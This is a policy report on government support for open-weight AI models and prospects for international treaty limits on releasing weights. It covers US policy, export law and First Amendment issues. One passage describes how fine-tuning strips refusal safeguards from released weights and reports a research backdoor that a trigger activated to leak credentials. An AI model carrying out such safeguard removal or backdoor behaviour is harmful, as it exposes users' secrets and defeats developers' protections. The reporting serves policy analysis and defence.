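# Government support for open-weight AI and the prospects for international limits on model release

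## What is an open-weight release, and what could a treaty ask of it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. The governments of the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates all promote open-weight models. Many researchers worry about these models because a sufficiently capable one could help its users mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and its developer could not recall it. States could respond with an international agreement on which weights developers may publish, and under what conditions. Such an agreement would need the consent of most of the governments that now promote open models.

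### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them billions of times using values called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, which means running enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusting the weights after each error. The trained weights are stored in a file. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, the file holds hundreds of billions of values and can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. In an open-weight release, the developer puts that file on a public site, usually Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

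A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Users of GPT-5 or Claude send requests over the internet and get answers back without receiving the weights. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer or switch the model off. AI Central reported that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. Nobody can remotely retire a copy of Llama that is on someone else's computer.

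Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make the model "open source", though people often use that term for open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the term for systems whose terms let users freely use, study, modify and share them. IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026), relaying the Initiative's account, says open-weight releases usually lack the training code, the training dataset and a proper description of the data. Without those, an outsider cannot reproduce the model or audit how it was made. OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, comes with all of its training materials, while Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss do not. The OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can release or withhold code, documentation and data separately.

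The weights are the part of a release that matters most for a treaty, because someone who has them can retrain the model for harmful purposes without knowing what data its developer used. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

### Why nobody can take a release back

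Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. By outside measurements, it was no more than a generation behind the American frontier, the highest capability anyone had reached at the time. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). In the eleven days between, a government could still have asked Moonshot to wait, run more tests or keep the weights private. Asking after 27 July would have achieved very little, because people already had copies that they could pass on and that would keep working even if Moonshot deleted the original.

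Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards against misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, which the holder can change through further training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. AI Central says one common method takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning fine-tuning weakened a model's safety behaviour and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Help Net Security, in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), reported a deliberate case. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, using a public dataset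 and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the altered model inside a coding tool, a trigger made it reveal the project's credentials.

No one needs permission to download open weights. Downloads don't go through customs, and the receiving state has no say in whether its residents make them. The developer's own government has no say either, unless a domestic law provides otherwise. A country that forbids its companies to publish weights will still have foreign weights on its citizens' computers the day they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the diplomatic conclusion that managing open-weight misuse is "a shared international interest".

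A release is not dangerous just because it is permanent. Most published models are weak, and the largest need expensive hardware to run. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in the joint paper covered by Help Net Security that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The OECD recommends asking how much risk publication adds, which may be small if anyone can already buy the same ability through a closed model or find it with a search engine. But the OECD also warns that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single decision approved.

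### Six obligations, from notice to prohibition

A release obligation is any duty that a developer or state must meet before or when weights go public. The table lists these obligations from lightest to heaviest.

| Obligation | What the developer must do | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Report the planned release to its government, which informs the others | Whether notice came before the weights did |
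| Testing | Run agreed tests for dangerous abilities and submit the results | The results, by repeating the tests on the published file |
| Safeguards | Build in agreed protections, such as removing hazardous material from the training data | Whether the protections survive its own attempts to strip them out |
| Delay | Hold the weights back for a fixed period | The dates, if the period starts with a public event |
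| Ban above a capability threshold | Keep closed any model that reaches a defined level of dangerous ability | Test results before release, given access; any published model afterwards |
| Ban on all frontier weights | Keep closed every model at or near the highest capability of the time | Whether the weights of any such model have appeared |

Verifying compliance is in one respect easier here than in most arms control, because publishing weights, unlike enriching uranium or training a model, cannot be done in secret. Any other party can download the file and test it the same day. But by then the breach cannot be undone, so for every obligation except notice, the useful checks come before release. Those checks require access to a model whose weights are still a trade secret and perhaps a national-security asset.

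The least demanding requirement a treaty could impose is advance notice of a release. Notice would not prevent the release, but a foreign government warned that a strong hacking model will appear in thirty days could use that time to fix its own software.

If a treaty required testing before release, states would have to agree on whose tests count. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly, so one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. States would also need assurance that the published file is the one that was tested. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for a similar purpose, to let recipients confirm that a file matches the original, and a treaty could use the same technique. Even with signatures,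 a test result can go out of date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that someone may discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better. A developer can respond to that discovery if the model is closed, but cannot recall a model it has already published.

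Safeguards face the retraining problem described above. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested for this by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, and reported that the result stayed below its high capability thresholds. But evaluators still struggle to measure how well safeguards hold up against real attackers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists sixteen unsolved technical challenges. A treaty clause that required only "adequate safeguards" would therefore leave much open to dispute.

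Whether other states can verify a delay before release depends largely on the date it is counted from. They can see when a company first sells access to a model, but they would have to take the company's word for when it finished training.

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, for example in cyberattack or biology, at which a stricter duty begins. Such thresholds create tiered governance, in which developers can publish weaker models freely and requirements tighten as ability rises. China may be moving in this direction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 13 August 2026) describes an emerging approach in which basic models are released freely, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. Capability thresholds are easier to apply to release than to training, because evaluators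 can examine a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they settle for limiting computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

The last obligation, a ban on releasing any frontier weights, would require a definition of "frontier" instead of tests for danger. If that definition moves as models improve, a model banned this year could be published once closed models are far enough ahead, so the ban would amount to a long delay. A fixed definition would ban every model above a set threshold, however far closed models had advanced. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, and the choice matters a great deal to countries whose developers trail the leaders.

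None of the six accounts for a thief or a disgruntled employee publishing weights that the developer meant to keep private. If the upload is anonymous, other states may not know whom to blame. The *Singapore Consensus* lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models among its research priorities.

### Rules about where a model comes from

Some of the measures that governments debated in 2026 are origin-based restrictions, which apply to models from a particular country whatever their capability. Calls in the United States to ban Chinese open-weight models are the leading example. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes such a ban and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home. A related approach is to put pressure on the companies themselves. On 24 July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for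 Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration was certain to add some Chinese technology firms to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export controlled goods without a licence.

A state can restrict models by country of origin without a treaty or the consent of the country it targets. But a restriction on Chinese models would cover harmless ones while leaving out dangerous American models, and the restricted weights would stay online for the rest of the world. Enforcement is difficult even at home, because third parties modify, repackage and redistribute open models, and a company may not know whose model it is running.

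Uren also reported in July that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Publishing weights exports them to the whole world, so a Chinese export ban on certain weights would in practice forbid Chinese developers to publish them. That would be a release obligation, but one that China imposed on itself and could lift at any time. Such a control can work only if it applies before publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control once the weights are public, and that export controls help only at the right chokepoints.

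### What proposals of 2025 and 2026 say about release

Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In November 2025 they published a complete draft agreement of fifteen articles. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

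None of the draft's fifteen articles prohibits publishing weights; the draft limits training instead. Under Article IV, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds". The thresholds are 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations performed in training) for a new model and 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

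The training ceiling would have much of the effect of a release ban, because developers could not publish the weights of new models they were not allowed to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Developers could presumably still publish the weights of models below the ceiling.

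The draft can do little about weights already in circulation. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the training ceiling, many of them with public weights, and the notes to Article IV acknowledge that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". The lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop people from substantially improving those models, but it would not stop anyone from removing their safeguards. By the draft's figures, sixteen NVIDIA H100 processors need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so one running for ten hours performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁹, less than a two-thousandth of the ceiling. Fine-tuning jobs of that size are routine.

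Article VIII comes closest to a rule on publication. Parties must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", such as methods for training much more capable systems, and the article lists publishing as a form of sharing. A release that disclosed a prohibited method would probably be covered. It is unclear whether a release of only the weights would be, since the article never mentions weights.

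The appendices do include release among the preparatory steps. One recommends that the United States work with China to "establish open-model-weight and evaluation standards" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another outlines a scenario in which the two countries notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. If "deployment" includes publishing weights, this advance notice is the first obligation in the table.

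The pattern fits Astral Codex Ten's observation, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals were incompatible with them treated this as collateral damage. The post was written after more than a hundred technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights in July 2026.

Proposals that deal directly with release tend not to be addressed to treaty negotiators. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want models opened "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", and direct their recommendations to developers, evaluators, standard-setters and policymakers. *Can open weight models ever be safe?*, also from the Centre, calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. Either text could supply the content of a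 treaty clause, though neither drafts one.

### The argument that a limit is out of reach

Anyone who does want a treaty on release soon meets an objection, which runs as follows.

1. A limit on release works only if every state whose developers can train the models in question observes it.
2. Those states promote open-weight models as a matter of policy.
3. A state will not accept a limit on something it promotes.
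4. Therefore a limit on release is out of diplomatic reach.

The states in the first premise are the likely treaty parties, meaning those whose developers can train frontier or near-frontier models. "Limit" could mean any of the six obligations.

The first premise follows from how easily weights spread across borders. If three governments restrict releases and a fourth does not, people everywhere can still download the fourth country's model. Scher and colleagues make a parallel claim about training, that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

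The plainest evidence for the second premise comes from China. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, and the Atlantic Council judged that this made China's lead in open weights explicit state policy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* adds that government support has played a substantial role in Chinese open-weight development but is not guaranteed to continue. The third premise is about how governments behave, so it can be confirmed only by what they do.

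A small calculation shows how demanding the first premise is. Suppose that four states can train a certain dangerous model, that each refrains from releasing it with probability 0.9, and that each decides independently of the rest. The figure of 0.9 is an illustration and no one has measured it. The chance that none of them releases the model is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

If four capable states each independently refrain from release with a probability of 0.9, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one releases the weights. With two such states, the chance of no release would be 0.81. For four states to reach a 0.9 chance of no release, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.974.

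Independence is a strong assumption, and it puts the chance of no release near the bottom of the possible range. If each of the four states still has a 0.9 chance of refraining but their decisions depend on one another, the chance that none releases can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. It is 0.6 if the lapses never coincide, because the four separate risks of 0.1 add up to 0.4. It is 0.9 if the lapses always coincide, so that either every state refrains or every state releases. A working agreement would push the chance towards 0.9, because each government's restraint would depend on seeing restraint from the others. A shared shock, such as an attack with an open-weight model that frightened every government at once, could do the same.

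Rivalry can lower the 0.9 for every state at once, before anyone has released anything. A government that expects a competitor to publish next month gives up little by publishing this month, and may gain the users who would otherwise have adopted the competitor's model.

The calculation also treats each state as a single decision-maker deciding once. A country may have half a dozen capable developers, and its 0.9 chance of holding back has to account for all of them, along with theft and leaks. States also face the decision repeatedly. If each state has a 0.9 chance of holding back in any one year, and the years are also independent, the chance that all four hold back for three years is 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

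## What does the United States government support, and what does it restrict?

As of 24 November 2026, the United States government supported open-weight models from American developers and did not ask to test them before release. It had ordered civilian agencies to remove one Chinese developer's models, and it was considering measures that would apply to private companies. Most of the support consisted of policy statements and exemptions, which a president can withdraw without asking Congress.

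### The position before 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the government and share the results of their safety tests. It made no exception for models whose weights would be made public. The order also told the Commerce Department to study open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

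NTIA assessed how much risk publishing model weights adds, as the OECD also recommends. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restricting them later. It advised the government to impose no restrictions for the time being, but to collect evidence about what the models could do, compare it with agreed warning signs, and limit access to weights if those signs appeared. This was a form of tiered governance, but NTIA did not set the capability thresholds.

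The report had little power on its own. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Nathan Lambert of AI2 found the report far more positive about open models than Biden's order, but much less able to set the government's agenda. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which also ended the reporting requirement.

### What the AI Action Plan promised

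The policy that replaced it, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), has a short section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", which gives practical reasons first. Startups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and public agencies can run one on data too sensitive to send to a vendor. Academic researchers often need the weights themselves to do rigorous experiments.

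The White House plan also gives a strategic reason for supporting open models. They might become the global standard in parts of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The plan therefore says the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values". This strategic value depends on the world building on American models rather than someone else's. If only American developers had to withhold their weights, the United States would lose the advantage the White House wanted to gain. It would lose less under a limit that bound Chinese developers equally, but the plan doesn't discuss one.

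The most important sentence for a treaty is the White House's statement that whether and how to release a model "is fundamentally up to the developer", while the federal government "should create a supportive environment for open models". Taken at face value, this conflicts with a ban on release, whether above a capability threshold or for all frontier weights, and probably with a compulsory delay. A notice requirement is easier to reconcile with it, since a developer who must announce a release still decides whether to make it. So is a testing requirement, provided that a bad result doesn't allow the government to block the release. The sentence is a statement of policy and doesn't bind anyone, including the administration that wrote it.

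The plan also expresses wariness of international rules in general. A separate section criticizes too many international bodies for advocating "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies have influenced some of them. It directs American diplomats to push for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. That is a hostile starting point for a release agreement, though the plan opposes regulation the White House considers burdensome, not every possible agreement.

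### Which of the promises the government kept

The section on open models ends with five recommended actions. It sets no budget for any of them.

The first of the White House's proposals is to improve the financial market for computing power. A startup or laboratory that wants a large block of processors must often sign a long contract with a big cloud company. Lambert put the usual commitment at two to three years for a thousand processors. The White House proposed spot and forward markets like those for commodities, so that buyers could pay the current price for processors they need now or fix a price for later. This would help developers who can pay for one training run but not for three years of rent.

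Two more actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives academics computing time, data and access to commercial models. The White House wanted technology companies to contribute more to it and a permanent body to run it. Lambert supported both but thought their effect would be limited, because the NAIRR gives small amounts of computing power to many people, whereas training a strong open model takes a large amount in one place.

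The fourth action is a new national strategic plan for AI research, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under the fifth, NTIA is to bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, to an AI2 project that builds fully open models for science. This is the clearest case of the federal government paying for open models, although none of the five actions had called for it. The foundation also invited proposals to run a NAIRR operations centre, as the third action recommended. Lambert, whose employer received the AI2 award, had noted in July that a recent budget law let companies count AI training as research expenditure, but he thought this mostly helped large firms.

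There is less evidence on the other actions. In August 2026 the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology that named 15 critical areas and listed 12 subfields under AI. Its 24 pages don't mention open weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission isn't a change of policy. Stan added that OSTP still had to deliver an AI plan, which may well be the research plan promised thirteen months earlier. It's unclear whether NTIA ever held its meetings.

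The best evidence on computing power is that Republicans in Congress were still asking for it in November 2026, which suggests the government had not yet provided it. A Reuters article of 24 November, which The Straits Times ran as *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, credited the administration with "a few steps" in support of open weights, citing public statements by the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and an exemption from testing. The exemption probably matters most to developers, and it cost the government nothing.

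### June 2026: the government asks to see models first

In an executive order on the risks of advanced models, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described this as a sharp turn for an administration that had begun by revoking Biden's order on AI. Of the six release obligations, Trump's order includes notice, testing and a delay of up to a month, all of them voluntary.

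Ten days later, in a letter dated 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new closed models from Anthropic. The administration had lifted them by 1 July, when ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) described the end of a "weekslong ban" tied to cybersecurity concerns.

The episode is the best evidence that this administration will restrict a model because of its capabilities, even when the developer is an American national champion. The restriction also depended on the models being closed. Anthropic held the only copies, so the department could stop access and later allow it again. To have the same control over an open-weight model, the government would have to know about the release in advance.

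### August 2026: open-weight models get an exemption

The order left open which models the government would test. On 4 August the White House went through a testing framework with staff from the leading AI companies. Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). It would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

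Under the framework, a company volunteers a model for testing if the model is American and closed and shows "state-of-the-art" ability in cybersecurity and cyberattack on benchmark tests. The United States therefore already has a capability threshold, but it applies only to closed models, which the developer could still withdraw if a danger appeared after release. An American company could publish the weights of an equally capable model without being asked to submit it for testing.

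There is a case for exempting open models from testing. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. If the strongest open model is always weaker than a closed model the government has already tested, testing the open one separately adds less. Small developers would also find the cost of testing harder to bear than OpenAI would. But the case depends on open models lagging behind, and in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come within a generation of the American frontier. An exemption based on openness alone would still apply if the lag disappeared.

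The exemption may be less complete than it looks. On 5 August, China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the framework in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026). Citing American press reports, Xinhua said that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. Such a rule would be close to what NTIA recommended in 2024, but the evidence for it is second-hand and rests on unnamed people. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Xinhua cited, the White House did not intend to publish the framework, and even the companies it covers might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently from the government.

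The prospects for a treaty depend heavily on whether the caveat is real. If it is, American officials already accept that a sufficiently capable open-weight model should be tested before release, and the disagreement is over where to set the threshold. If it isn't, negotiators would be asking the US government to impose a duty on open developers from which it had deliberately exempted them.

### November 2026: "strong support"

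In the most recent official statement, on 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. According to Reuters, the reason is that open models give startups dependable and cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The day before the statement, Nvidia's board had announced that it would reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President Vance had personally intervened, in part because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that connection. Huang had earlier written the industry letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights, and open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips. If the account is right, support for open weights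 had become important enough that it helped persuade the president to intervene in a company's choice of chief executive.

However, the official expressed "strong support" for a whole category of technology and was not answering a question about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. By then, nobody in the administration had said publicly what it would do if an American developer proposed to publish such a model.

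### The order against DeepSeek

None of this support extends to Chinese models. The strongest measure against them is Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed on 24 July 2026 and published in the Federal Register on 20 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives the order's legal basis as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from federal purchasing.

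The DHS order requires civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and its affiliates. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with anything other companies have developed using "DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems because other authorities govern them. Agencies can apply for exceptions within 60 days after the order was issued, for instance to protect a critical function, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

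The department called DeepSeek's models a source of "multiple threat vectors". It said that DeepSeek keeps servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access to private companies' data. It also said that DeepSeek collects personal information when users open accounts and may track them, that what officials type into its applications could become intelligence about Americans, and that the models themselves may contain malware. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the department citing research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

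Most of these concerns are about a service that DeepSeek runs. An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't open a DeepSeek account or send prompts to China. The malware concern does apply to a downloaded model, and a hidden backdoor in weights is a serious possibility, as the ProjectDiscovery experiment with Qwen showed. But flaws in a phone app are little evidence of flaws in the weights. The order treats both cases the same, so a contractor's product built on locally run DeepSeek weights must also be removed.

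None of DHS's stated grounds concerns dangerous abilities, such as skill in hacking or biology, and the order covers DeepSeek's small, weak models as well as its best one. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, noted that the order does not affect private computers or personal use. Anyone in the United States who wants to misuse a DeepSeek model can therefore still download it.

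The order followed several smaller ones. The Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Commerce Department and the Navy stopped staff from using it on government devices, and New York, Tennessee and Virginia restricted its use by state employees. In response to the DHS order, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry objected to the "over-generalization of national security".

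### Other measures against Chinese models

Other proposals from 2026 follow the same pattern. In July the press reported that the administration was considering bans on particular Chinese companies, and Uren was certain at the time that some would be added to the Entity List. A listing would hurt a company that needs American chips or software, but it would not stop Americans from using the company's models, because downloading published weights is not an export.

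In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of closed American ones. According to ExecutiveGov, the six companies they named are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' complaint is mainly that the companies took something that wasn't theirs, but it also has some connection with capability, since distillation is one way for a developer to shorten the capability lag.

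In mid-November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The rule was still under consideration on 24 November. It would leave the models legal and rely on companies' embarrassment or customers' worries to reduce their use.

The same month, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, asked the government to go further by barring federal agencies and contractors from using any Chinese open-weight model and giving American developers of open models more computing power. A report from their committees described how much American companies had come to rely on Chinese weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses the report's findings.

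The committees used data from OpenRouter, an American service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens (the chunks of text that models process) requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes companies that run the weights on their own machines, so the real share could be higher. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and may not be typical of American businesses. American models could cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

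Uren thought the report did not explain the danger well. The committees wrote that the risks were growing as Chinese models improved, but also that ordinary security checks might not find any problem. Uren thought the second point was true of every AI system, wherever it came from. The companies seemed to be taking sensible precautions. DoorDash, for example, treated all output from its models as untrusted. He thought the larger risk was economic, that America would come to depend on Chinese models because they were good enough and much cheaper. The committees described this dependence as a deliberate Chinese strategy.

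If dependence is the problem, the remedy is more American open-weight models, which is the recommendation Uren liked best. The same reasoning favors making those models better. Neither step would reduce misuse, because a terrorist or a criminal gang can use an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one.

The table applies the policies of late November 2026 to four models.

| Model | Does the government ask to test it before release? | Does the DeepSeek order cover it? | May a private person use it? |
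|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model with leading cyberattack ability | Yes, on a voluntary basis | No | Yes, on the developer's terms |
| American open-weight model with the same ability | No, though a later review is possible | No | Yes |
| Small, weak DeepSeek model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot's strongest open-weight model | No | No | Yes |

Of the models in the table, agencies must remove only the weakest, and the government asks to test only the one whose developer could still withdraw it. Even the origin-based restriction in the last row is narrow, since it names a company and not a country. The House chairs' proposal would close that gap for agencies and contractors, but it would change nothing in the second row, which a release agreement would have to address.

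### What export law covers

Export controls are the one US legal tool that seems designed for limiting the release of model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it applied that power to weights for the first time. The AI Diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, to much of the world.

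The rule did not restrict published weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed models.

The rule never had much effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) recounts, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, as part of a new rule about chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

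The new rule is also based on origin, and it targets training. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips have been renting them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, computing power above a set limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. An NVIDIA H100 counts for a little under 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If the rule works, it will slow the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open weights, although it does not restrict publication itself.

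WilmerHale doubted that BIS had the authority for all of the rule. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress had not passed the bill. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the lawyers took as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The administration was evidently ready to stretch the export statute to hold China back. A rule against publishing American weights might stretch it further, and would restrict the companies the White House says it wants to help.

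Such a rule would also have to overcome a general principle of American export law. The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. A company may therefore need a licence to email secret technical data to a customer abroad, but generally does not need one to put the same data online for everyone. The principle protects scientific exchange and avoids requiring licences for material that is already public, which would achieve nothing.

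But the principle comes from the Commerce Department's own regulations, which the department can amend, and it has made exceptions. It still controls some published encryption software, a remnant of the encryption dispute of the 1990s. Since 2020, it has also controlled files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. The firearm exception is the closer parallel to weights because it covers a digital file that does something dangerous when a machine runs it, even though the file is on the open internet. The department could write a similar exception for weights above a capability threshold, which would require American developers to get a licence before posting them.

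The June letter to Anthropic suggests that the department could also act quickly against a single model. The department restricted two named models even though BIS had by then spent a year declining to enforce the only rule written for weights. It is less clear whether the department could use a letter to stop a company from publishing a model, because the company could argue that the regulations do not restrict publication.

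### The First Amendment

A developer could also argue in court that the restriction violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights.

The developer would start from cases about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which grew out of the encryption dispute, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers study and learn from published weights, so the developer could argue that it publishes them for the same purpose. A requirement to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts are least willing to accept.

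The government would answer that nobody reads weights, and that people download them mainly to run them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still allowed a ban on posting it because the ban targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. Under that approach, the government would have to show that restricting weights serves an important interest and that the restriction is no broader than that interest requires. Few interests are more important than preventing biological attacks, so the dispute would probably be over whether the restriction is too broad.

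A capability threshold fits this reasoning better than a ban on all frontier weights. The government could cite the risk from weapons to defend a rule against publishing models that a defined test shows can help make them. It would have more trouble defending a rule that also covered harmless models because they were new and powerful. A requirement to give notice before release would burden developers least and should be the easiest to defend, though a court might still object if officials could use the notice period to pressure companies whose views they disliked.

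Restrictions based on a model's country of origin also raise a First Amendment problem, because Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. A ban on private downloads of Chinese weights would invite comparison with that law. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), however, the court upheld a law forcing the sale or closure of a Chinese-owned app, largely because of the data the app collected about its American users. That reasoning would help the government defend restrictions on DeepSeek's own app, but it would help much less with restrictions on weights that run on an American's laptop and send no data to anyone.

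The DeepSeek order avoids most of this because the government has wide freedom to choose what software its own agencies use. For the same reason, the order is not a precedent for restricting what a private company may publish.

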